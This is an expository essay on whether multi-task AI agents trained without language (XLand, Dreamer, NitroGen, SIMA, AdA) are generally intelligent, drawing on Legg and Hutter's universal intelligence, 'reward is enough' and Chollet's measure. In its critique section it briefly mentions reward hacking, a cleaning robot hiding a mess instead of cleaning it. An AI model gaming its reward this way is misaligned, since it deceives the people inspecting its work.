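# Whether agents that learn many tasks without language count as generally intelligent

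## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the breadth and skill of a human. Most discussion of AGI concerns language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. But a separate line of research trains AI systems to act in video games, simulators and robot bodies, and some of these systems can do dozens or even thousands of tasks without ever reading, writing or hearing human language. Whether they are generally intelligent depends on what "general" means, and people who study intelligence use the word in several incompatible ways.

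In July 2021, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) presented an agent that controls a figure in XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, floors, cubes, spheres and pyramids, in which software generates both the landscapes and the games. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained it on about 700,000 games and then tested it on games kept out of training, such as versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. It earned at least some reward in every test level that a human could solve. The researchers call such agents "generally capable", but this one can only move, look around, grab objects and use a gadget, and the movable objects in its world come in three colours and four shapes. To count as generally intelligent, it might need to play more games, learn faster or be able to hold a conversation. Or perhaps nothing would be enough, because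 the label never fits anything.

### Basic terms

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. The XLand agent receives a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels, a few readings such as whether it is holding something, and its current goal; it outputs movements. The *environment* is the world, game or simulator in which the agent acts and which scores it. XLand is an environment, and so is each Atari game.

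*Reward* is the number that training tries to increase. In XLand the reward $r_t$ is 1 at every time step $t$ at which the agent's goal holds and 0 at every other step, and training aims to maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

where $T$ is 900 steps, or two minutes of play, and the discount $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes early reward worth more than late reward. (A point earned a hundred steps later counts for about 37% as much.) *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error to increase reward: if an agent wanders up to a purple sphere and that happens to pay, training makes it likelier to go there next time. The part of the XLand agent that picks actions never receives the reward as an input. Reward only steers the changes to its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, so during a test the agent has nothing but its goal and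 its observations from which to work out whether it has succeeded.

*Imitation learning* trains an agent to copy recorded actions, without using reward. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing network of the same name that was trained this way on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Some players post videos with a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, where the pressed buttons light up. The researchers extracted the button presses from those pictures and trained the network to produce the same presses from the game image alone.

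A *world model* is a learned predictor of how an environment changes when the agent acts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system whose world model can take five images of a maze and a list of upcoming actions and predict the next 45 frames. Dreamer improves its behaviour largely by learning from such predictions. One network predicts the result of an action, another estimates how much reward the action would lead to, and a third learns to choose actions accordingly.

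*Transfer* is learning a new task faster or better because of earlier training on other tasks. To measure it, Magne and colleagues left one game out of NitroGen's training, then trained the finished network on that game with a limited amount of data and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch. The earlier training raised task completion by 10% on average across different amounts of data, and by up to 52% on one kind of task when data was scarce. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement could mean going from 50% of tasks to 55%. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) studies transfer in world models. It adapts models trained on 70 simulated control tasks to ten new ones at once, and also requires them to largely keep their old skills.

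### Three grades of contact with language

An agent can have no contact with human language, receive its instructions in language, or have a language model at its core.

The XLand agent belongs in the group with no contact, though this needs some defence. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the blog post that announced the work, has the players receiving "a text description of their goal". That is loose. According to the list of inputs that Stooke and colleagues give, the goal arrives as two six-by-six grids of numbers. One grid picks out elementary conditions from a catalogue of 212, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. The other marks each condition as required (1), forbidden (−1) or irrelevant (0). Together the grids encode a logical formula such as

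$$(\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

which pays out when conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or when 2, 3 and 4 all do. English versions like "be near the purple cube" are translations for human readers. The same goes for AdA, a later agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained in an extended XLand; its designers write the goals in what they call "a synthetic language" and feed the agent an encoding.

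A formal code of this kind is not human language. It carries none of what people have written about the world, and it can describe only a handful of coloured shapes to the agent. But it has "and", "or" and "not", and its parts recombine freely. Someone who thinks language matters to intelligence because it stores human knowledge can ignore these features, but someone who thinks its structure matters probably should not, because the designers have given the agent a little of that structure.

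NitroGen shows how hard it is to keep language out altogether. Magne and colleagues started from a robot-control design, removed the part that processes language, and chose test tasks in which the opening image is enough to show what to do. But they kept an image encoder, SigLIP 2, that had already been trained on images paired with text, and some of the gameplay videos show livestream chats. Although NitroGen receives no instructions, language had some part in shaping it, so it is at best a borderline member of the group.

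The clearest case of language as instruction is the first SIMA agent, also from Google DeepMind. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes training it to follow open-ended English instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in many 3D games, using the same screen, keyboard and mouse as a human player. The agent could not reply. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another language-conditioned system, Newt, a single world model that covers hundreds of control tasks. Such agents need more than an understanding of language. As Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, an instruction to gather some resource makes sense in many games, but the agent still has to recognise the resource in each one, find out what it can do with it and press the right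 buttons.

In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team describe an agent they built by training a version of Gemini, Google's language model, further on gameplay mixed with its original kind of data. The agent, also called SIMA 2, outputs keystrokes as text, which a program converts into key presses, and it can reason in words and talk to its user. When such an agent does well in an unfamiliar game, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from experience of acting and how much from text. The team tested SIMA 2 on Minecraft partly to see how far it could rely on what Gemini already knew about the game.

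Gato, probably the best-known "generalist agent", was trained partly on language, so it does not count as an agent without language, although people often cite it as one. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained this one network by imitation on 604 tasks, including Atari games, block stacking with a real robot arm, image captioning and chat. Text and captioned or annotated images made up 14.7% of the training mix. A further 9% came from BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds where the agent follows verbal instructions. Most of the training data was therefore not language, and in the control tests the researchers by default showed Gato a recording of the task rather than describing it. Still, Gato's successes alone don't show what an agent could do without any text.

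### One algorithm or one network

"Learns many tasks" can mean that one algorithm can be trained separately on each task, or that a single trained network can do them all. Dreamer is general in the first sense. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings to train it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft, where it became the first algorithm to find diamonds from scratch without human data. But each task gets its own network. After nine days of learning to find diamonds on one graphics processor, a copy of Dreamer has learned nothing about Pong, and researchers must train a new network to play it. DeepMind makes the same point about AlphaZero, which reached championship strength in chess, shogi and Go but trained on each game separately. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model across domains as future work.

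The XLand agent, Gato and NitroGen are multi-task agents, meaning that one set of trained weights does all the tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) describes another, trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, with 46 more reserved for testing. An agent that does many tasks with shared weights will not necessarily succeed at new ones, because its network might in principle hold hundreds of unrelated skills. Luo and colleagues therefore treat success in an unseen game as an additional test.

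We could apply the word "intelligent" to Dreamer's learning algorithm or to the network it trains. The case for the algorithm is that a newborn child can do very little but is impressive for how much it can learn to do, and Dreamer is somewhat similar because it starts from nothing in each domain and learns. However, a person who takes up cooking uses the same brain and keeps whatever chess they knew, while Dreamer carries nothing from one task to the next. For a question about *agents*, the trained network seems the more natural thing to judge, but this is a choice, and someone who sees intelligence as primarily the ability to learn would judge the algorithm instead.

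AdA blurs the line between an agent and the procedure that trains it. The Adaptive Agents Team trained AdA on such a variety of tasks that the finished network can itself learn. With its weights frozen, it experiments in an unfamiliar task, remembers what happened over repeated attempts and improves within minutes. What it learns does not carry over to the next task, though, because the setup clears its memory after the last attempt at each task.

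### Three questions in one

People who disagree about whether agents without language are generally intelligent are often not answering the same question.

Some people ask whether such agents have general intelligence *to some degree*, which is the question closest to what Stooke and colleagues claim. They say that general capability "is not strictly defined" and offer guidelines instead: an agent should fail completely on as few tasks as possible, be competent on as many as possible, and favor breadth over excellence at a few things. DeepMind's announcement makes a similarly limited claim, that the agents are "starting to be generally capable within this task space". Someone could accept all of this and still think the XLand agent has less general intelligence than a mouse.

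Others want to know whether any present agent without language reaches *human level*. The XLand agent plainly does not, on almost any account of human abilities. Claims of human-like performance in this field tend to be much narrower than they sound. The Adaptive Agents Team reports that AdA adapts to new tasks about as fast as trained human players do. This result is striking, but it concerns only speed of adaptation inside XLand, where the humans could use only a small part of what they know.

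A further question is whether an agent could ever reach human level without language. Existing agents provide less evidence about this, because one success would settle the matter but any number of failures might be due to small networks, poor environments or a lack of interest and money. An agent with human-level abilities in everything else could also presumably learn a language if someone taught it one, and it would then no longer be an agent without language. The question therefore has to be whether an agent could reach that level *before* acquiring language, which depends partly on what language does for human thought.

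The answers to these questions can differ. An agent's inability to write an email is a good reason to deny that it has reached human level, but not to deny that it has any general intelligence. And someone can be impressed by the XLand agent's versatility without believing that more training of the same kind would eventually produce an agent that can do science.

### Five views

Most of these disagreements come from five views of general intelligence. On the first, an agent is generally intelligent if it does well enough across a wide enough range of environments, with or without language. On the second, general intelligence is the ability to master new things with little experience or built-in knowledge, so a long list of skills that took enormous amounts of practice is weak evidence of it. On the third, the standard is the human range of abilities, which includes reading, writing and conversation,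 so an agent without language falls short however well it acts. People who hold the fourth view reject the question because they think every intelligence, including ours, is specialised. On the fifth, general thought requires language, so an agent without it would stay narrow no matter how many tasks it learned.

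## The view that success across many environments is enough

Early intelligence tests for people relied heavily on words, which some psychologists saw as a flaw. David Wechsler thought Alfred Binet's test put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage, so he included non-verbal problems in his own. John Raven went further with his progressive matrices, in which the test-taker only has to pick the shape that continues a pattern. If a verbal test can distort a comparison between two people, it will presumably distort a comparison between a person, a dog and a robot much more. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a definition that would fit all of these, as well as flies. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

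Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does not mention language. An agent that can talk will do better wherever talking helps, but this counts towards its intelligence only as good eyesight or a good memory would. Legg and Hutter likewise hold that understanding, creativity and consciousness matter to the extent that they change what an agent can achieve. Someone who believes that thought requires language can therefore accept the definition and predict that agents without language will do badly by it. The definition leaves the importance of language as something to find out, which is probably the best argument for it.

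There is also a practical reason to leave language out. A tester can tell a person what the goal is, but explaining things works poorly even with a dog or a cat. Legg and Hutter instead use the animal trainer's method, in which the tester rewards the right behaviour and the agent has to work out what brings the reward. They acknowledge that an agent capable of doing the task can still fail because it never discovered what the task was.

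### The formula

Legg and Hutter turn the sentence into an equation:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the "universal intelligence" of the agent $\pi$. An agent is any rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions and gives probabilities for the next action. This includes learning algorithms, because their behaviour depends on what has happened to them. An environment, $\mu$, is a similar rule that produces the next observation and reward, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.

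The remaining term, $K(\mu)$, is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a trillion coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

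Some such weighting is unavoidable because $E$ is infinite, and equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. This is also why Legg and Hutter think that the No Free Lunch theorem, which assumes equal weights, does not apply to their measure. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average if simple environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason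 for the weights.

The formula sensibly ranks specialists low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with an almost trivial agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. This simple agent would lose every game of chess, but it can learn some regularity in almost any environment, so its $\Upsilon$ is higher than Deep Blue's.

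### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments: two simple control tasks, such as keeping a dial in range, and a conversation. The values of $K$ used here are much smaller than real ones to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First control task | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second control task | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
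| Conversation | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A is good at control and cannot talk. Agent B converses perfectly and is bad at everything else. Their totals are

$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{4} + \frac{0.8}{8} + 0 = 0.325$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.2}{4} + \frac{0.2}{8} + \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.076$$

So by this measure, A is more than four times as intelligent as B. If A also learned to converse perfectly, its score would rise only from 0.325 to about 0.326.

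But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure $K$ on a "reference machine", a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), and there are infinitely many of these to choose from. Imagine one that has a conversation simulator built in, so that a single bit is enough to start it, but which needs longer programs for the control tasks. The three values of $K$ might now be 6, 7 and 1, which makes the weights 1/64, 1/128 and 1/2. Then

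$$\Upsilon(A) = \frac{0.9}{64} + \frac{0.8}{128} + 0 \approx 0.02$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \frac{0.2}{64} + \frac{0.2}{128} + \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.50$$

Now B is about 25 times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed at all.

### How much the reference machine matters

The choice of universal machine can greatly change an environment's weight in $\Upsilon$, because $\Upsilon$ uses $K$ as an exponent. In the example, the complexity of conversation fell by nine bits, which raised its weight by a factor of 512. The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity, that the choice of machine hardly matters, applies to long strings. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred bits are negligible for a string with a complexity of a billion bits, but the same change in an exponent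 is not.

Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that the choice of machine could distort the ranking about as badly as possible.

Leike and Hutter's results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI weights every computable environment it might be in by its simplicity and by how well it fits experience so far, then picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but on its own reference machine it has the highest $\Upsilon$ of any agent. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.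 They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while agents that choose a different first action score close to 1.

Conversely, Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent acts as the chosen agent would, and permanently stops giving reward after the first deviation. Even an agent that does nothing can therefore score as almost maximally intelligent. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

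The XLand agent and every chatbot are computer programs, so by this theorem each scores near the top of the scale on some machine. The measure alone therefore cannot determine how much language matters to intelligence, because the weight given to conversation depends on the machine, which someone has to choose before applying the measure.

The objection that these machines are rigged and that nobody would use them requires an account of which machines are natural, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter, who agree that the machines are unnatural, describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the weights he was looking for do not exist. We could instead require that an acceptable machine be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. The theorems leave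 open whether sensible machines disagree much about real agents. In the case of language it seems quite likely that they would, since someone who mostly cares about how agents manage among people could reasonably want a machine that gives conversation a short description.

### From a definition to a test

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate $\Upsilon$. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) attributes this to the halting problem. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you would need to know what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever and no general method can identify them. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a defect in a definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

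Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test that runs on an ordinary computer. They took a tiny programming language, BF, which has eight basic symbols, and generated programs at random. Each program serves as an environment. It reads the agent's actions, and its first output is the reward and its second the observation. The agent's score is its average reward over $N$ such programs:

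$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{\hat{V}_1 + \hat{V}_2 + \cdots + \hat{V}_N}{N}$$

Each $\hat{V}_i$ is the reward the agent collected in one run of the $i$-th program. The formula no longer includes the weights $2^{-K}$ because the programs are generated at random, and each additional bit makes a program half as likely to be generated. Legg and Veness avoid the halting problem by discarding any program that takes more than 1,000 computation steps to respond. They also run each program with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

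Legg and Veness tested several simple learning algorithms, which ranked in the expected order when each had 100,000 steps to learn. From lowest to highest, they were random action, an algorithm that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard method called Q-learning, and a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs the AIXI approximation no longer ranked first, apparently because its more elaborate world model takes longer to learn. Small changes to the reference machine did not affect the results. This is mildly encouraging, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine and say that others are needed.

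It is less clear how people would do. In a related test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, humans scored no better than simple Q-learning, though Legg and Veness suspect that its randomly structured environments suited algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans have much universal intelligence, since so much of the brain is devoted to processing input from the human senses. If a faithful version of the test gave the same result, a supporter could conclude that humans are less intelligent than we thought, but I suspect most readers would decide that the test was measuring something other than intelligence.

 

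A very simple machine like the one Legg and Veness use produces small abstract puzzles. They say that anyone who wants a complex machine should probably pick one that resembles the real world, so that a challenge is as likely to come up in the test as in life. A program of a few dozen BF symbols can hardly carry on a conversation, so their test gives language practically no weight, while a machine modelled on human life would give it a great deal. Either choice is defensible, depending on what the tester wants to know.

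### "Reward is enough"

The second main argument for this view requires only one environment, provided it is rich enough. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an agent pursuing one simple reward in such an environment will need nearly every ability we associate with intelligence. Its four authors all worked at DeepMind, and one, Richard Sutton, is among the founders of reinforcement learning.

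"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence therefore all serve one goal. According to the paper, the goal itself hardly matters. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation.

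Silver and colleagues explain language in the same way, as a means of obtaining reward. A speaker responds to a complicated series of observations, other people's sentences, with a complicated series of actions, the speaker's own sentences, in order to influence others and obtain more reward. An animal that understands a warning avoids being eaten, and one that can negotiate gets more food. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would benefit from following the family's conversation, because it could then predict the next mess. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the success of language models but doubt that predicting text is sufficient, because people use language for a purpose and in a physical setting, such as when two of them carry an awkward object, and they face new problems that no existing collection of text covers.

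On this account, the XLand agent has no language because nothing in XLand rewards using it. Its lack of language reflects the environment, and an equally good learner in a human household would have a reason to start talking.

This view combines two claims. The first is that if an environment demands an ability, an agent that actually maximises its reward there must have that ability, which is close to true by definition. The second is that agents learning by trial and error will learn to do so in practice, which Silver and colleagues call a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about how much experience it would take, and they grant that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Their evidence is AlphaZero, which discovered many aspects of Go and chess by trying to win, along with agents that play Atari games or grasp objects. They admit that these tasks are far narrower than anything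 an animal faces. None of the examples involves language, so the claim that reward would produce it remains an extrapolation.

Most of the published criticism is about whether one number can express everything an agent might want. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) argue against relying on a single number and defend methods that keep several objectives separate. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) accepts their objection, at least for AI meant to match the complexity of human motives, but adds that multiple rewards bring design problems of their own. Silver and colleagues had answered part of the objection in advance, writing that a single number can represent a weighted mixture of objectives or an aversion to risk, and that a solution to the general problem would also solve the special cases.

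*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more precisely that reward cannot represent goals that an agent is unable to rank against each other or refuses to trade off at any rate. For example, someone might hold that no amount of money makes up for betraying a friend. This is an objection to the "reward hypothesis", which says that rewards can express all goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether this hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Silver and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from their own hypothesis, which is about the abilities that come from pursuing any one reward. They could be right about those abilities even if rewards cannot express some human goals.

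*Agent-centric learning* (2025) raises the problem of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score. For example, a cleaning robot might hide a mess rather than clean it up. This is a serious practical problem, but it is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since hiding a mess from the person inspecting the kitchen takes some intelligence. None of these criticisms gives language a special role. Even if an agent needs ten rewards instead of one, language can still be just one of the things it learns to get them.

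### The "era of experience" and Sutton's position

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written when language models dominated the field. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, describes the paper as an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book. Silver and Sutton argue that AI will go beyond what it can learn from human data by learning from its own interactions. They expect four changes. Agents will live in long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. They will act and observe in their environments in many ways, rather than through "human dialogue alone". Their rewards will come from what happens in the world rather than from people's advance judgment of an action. And they will plan and reason about experience in ways that need not be human.

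The agents Silver and Sutton propose could use language freely, but they would not get most of their knowledge from what people have already written.

Sutton's own view goes further. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, without having one themselves. He said they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. He also thinks they lack goals, which he considers necessary for intelligence. He doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. He thinks that anyone who could explain a squirrel's mind would have done most of the work of explaining a human one, because language is only "a small veneer".

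Patel objected that no squirrel has gone to the moon. He also cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. In Henrich's example, no individual could work out all the steps of hunting seals in the Arctic, from making bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this account but still called it a small addition to trial and error, since "we were an animal before we had language". Humans were animals first, but that doesn't show that what came later is small, and even a small addition can make most of the difference to what a species achieves. However, Henrich's example is better evidence for imitation than for language, because a young hunter could learn a lot just by watching.

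Patel's other objection was that developers now train language models further by reinforcement learning, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so surely it had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton partly conceded this. He said that a system can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but that mathematics is a matter of computing consequences, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. His concession means that a language model can acquire a goal in Sutton's sense through further training. People still dispute how far that method extends beyond mathematics, and whether text is a good place to start.

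By 2026 Sutton had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complains that language models stop learning after release: "the weights never change". When the interviewer suggests that they do learn within a conversation, he repeats the point. His deeper reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complicated than any agent that the agent's knowledge will always be a rough approximation, and the agent must keep adjusting it to whatever part of the world it is in. He credits language models with showing how much a system can gain from more computation, although he expects the finite supply of human text to hold them back. According to Sequoia's introduction to the episode, he thinks they represent about a quarter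 of intelligence.

Sutton's objections to language models also apply to several agents without language, although people sometimes cite him in support of such agents. NitroGen learned by copying human players, and learning by imitation is what he dislikes about language models. AdA adapts to new tasks with frozen weights, and he was unimpressed when the interviewer credited language models with something similar. Dreamer fits his ideal better because it learns from its own actions and their results, but it starts from scratch in every domain. Sutton distinguishes learning from experience from learning from examples, and some agents without language learn from examples.

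### What this implies for present agents

$\Upsilon$ is a score with no threshold above which an agent counts as generally intelligent. On this view, the XLand agent has some general intelligence, and the useful questions are how much and compared with what.

Taken literally, the formula would probably give the XLand agent a low score. In most computable environments only the reward indicates the goal, but the finished agent relies on goal grids, which hardly any environment outside XLand would provide. Dreamer's learning algorithm might well score higher, because it can learn an unfamiliar environment from scratch using the reward. This follows from the way Legg and Hutter define an agent, though it will seem odd to anyone who thinks that one network with many skills must be more general than an algorithm that learns each task separately. Reward missed during learning lowers an agent's total,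 so the measure also favours quick learners.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber note that the same formula also works as a measure of intelligence over a smaller set than all computable environments. Someone could choose a large family of games, decide how much each counts, and report how an agent does on them. Over the games of XLand, the XLand agent would score well, and Deep Blue, which can't move around, would score close to the bottom. The general intelligence of present agents is measurable in this sense. But the score is only as informative as the family of games, and 700,000 games about coloured shapes are a narrow sample of what an agent could face. If the family includes conversation, an agent without language loses the reward available there and any other reward that requires language.

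## The view that what counts is how efficiently a system learns

An agent can do well at many games because it is intelligent or because it has had an enormous amount of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that AI researchers keep mistaking practice for intelligence. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It had learned a reduced version with 16 characters instead of over 100. Within days of the system's public release, non-champion players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

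Developers can "buy" skill, as he puts it, by writing their own knowledge of a task into a program or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has encountered along with a good response, then look up the most similar one whenever it faces a new situation. It would hardly generalise, but with unlimited data it could master any video game. We rightly infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a more general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because its skill came from its engineers.

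Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. He offers this definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. The definition treats intelligence as a property of the process that produces skills, so it applies to Dreamer's learning algorithm and not to the networks the algorithm trains.

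### The formula

In simplified form, a system's intelligence is

$$I = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{G}{P + E}\right]$$

*Value* is how much we care about the task, and *skill* is the level the system reaches. $G$ is the difficulty of generalising, $P$ is the system's built-in knowledge ("priors") and $E$ is its experience. The full version also averages over the possible courses of training.

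To define the last three terms, Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure of program length that appears in Legg and Hutter's formula. Take the shortest program that performs the task at the required level and call it the solution. Built-in knowledge is the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains:

$$P = 1 - \frac{K(\text{solution} \mid \text{untrained system})}{K(\text{solution})}$$

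The bar means "given", so the numerator is the length of the program you would still have to write starting from the untrained system. $P$ is 0 if the system contains nothing relevant and 1 if it contains the whole solution.

$G$ is the share of the solution still missing given the untrained system and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. $G$ is 0 if behaviour that was right in training is also right in the test. $E$ is the sum of the relevant new information available at each step of training. Repeating a lesson increases $E$ only if the learner has not yet absorbed it, so slow learners accumulate a larger total. $E$ can therefore exceed 1, while $P$ and $G$ cannot.

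Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task, and set value and skill to 1. Both have $G = 0.4$ and $P = 0.2$, but the fast learner needs $E = 0.6$ and the slow one $E = 3.8$. Their scores are

$$\frac{0.4}{0.2 + 0.6} = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.2 + 3.8} = 0.1$$

A program whose developers hard-coded the complete solution has $P = 1$, $E = 0$ and $G = 0$, so it scores 0 however well it plays. Huge amounts of training can raise $E$ and also lower $G$, because an agent that has practised in nearly every possible situation has little left to generalise to.

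### Built-in knowledge and language

Chollet doesn't think that an intelligent system should start as a blank slate. A learner has to make assumptions, and he thinks people learn quickly because they are born with good ones. He takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology:

- Objects hold together, keep existing and affect one another only through contact.
- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals and do so efficiently.
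- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

Much of this knowledge is common to humans and other primates. Chollet wants a test of human-like intelligence to assume this knowledge and nothing else. An AI with more built-in knowledge should not take the test, and one with less will be at a disadvantage.

Language is not on the list because people acquire it after birth, so a test that relied on it would partly measure how much the test-taker had already learned. He excludes arrows and the concepts "cat" and "dog" for the same reason. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses grids of coloured squares. The test-taker sees about three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

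An agent without language can score as high as any other system by this definition. But an agent that needs a vast amount of experience will score low, even if it learns hundreds of skills. The same is true of a language model, because the text it learned from also counts as experience or built-in knowledge.

### Practice on Atari games

Atari games are convenient for comparing learning speeds because researchers have trained agents on them for over a decade. *DQN* (Deep Q-Network) was the first algorithm to reach human level on most of these games from the screen image alone. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains the usual scale, on which random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%.

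DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game. At 60 frames a second, this comes to

$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{60 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24} \approx 39 \text{ days}$$

of play without a break. For the 49 games in the original experiment, *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) puts the total at about 5.2 years. The human standard, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is a person who has had two hours with the game. DQN thus needed roughly 500 times as much practice, and it had to begin again for every game. As *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

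For some years, researchers got better scores by giving agents more practice. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) found that the most ambitious projects had gone from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion frames, or over 47 years of play. Chollet thinks we learn little from this kind of progress.

Other researchers have tried to build agents that learn from less data. Their standard test, Atari 100k, allows 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play, on each of 26 games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human mean and median under this limit. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a stronger successor. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent agent, EASimulus. In the table, 1 is the human score.

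| Agent | Practice per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 39 days | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| EfficientZero | about 2 hours | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| EfficientZero V2 | about 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| EASimulus | about 2 hours | 1.82 | 0.77 |

Both versions of EfficientZero search through possible future moves before acting. Peng and colleagues left agents of this kind out of their comparison, so their claim to a record does not cover EfficientZero.

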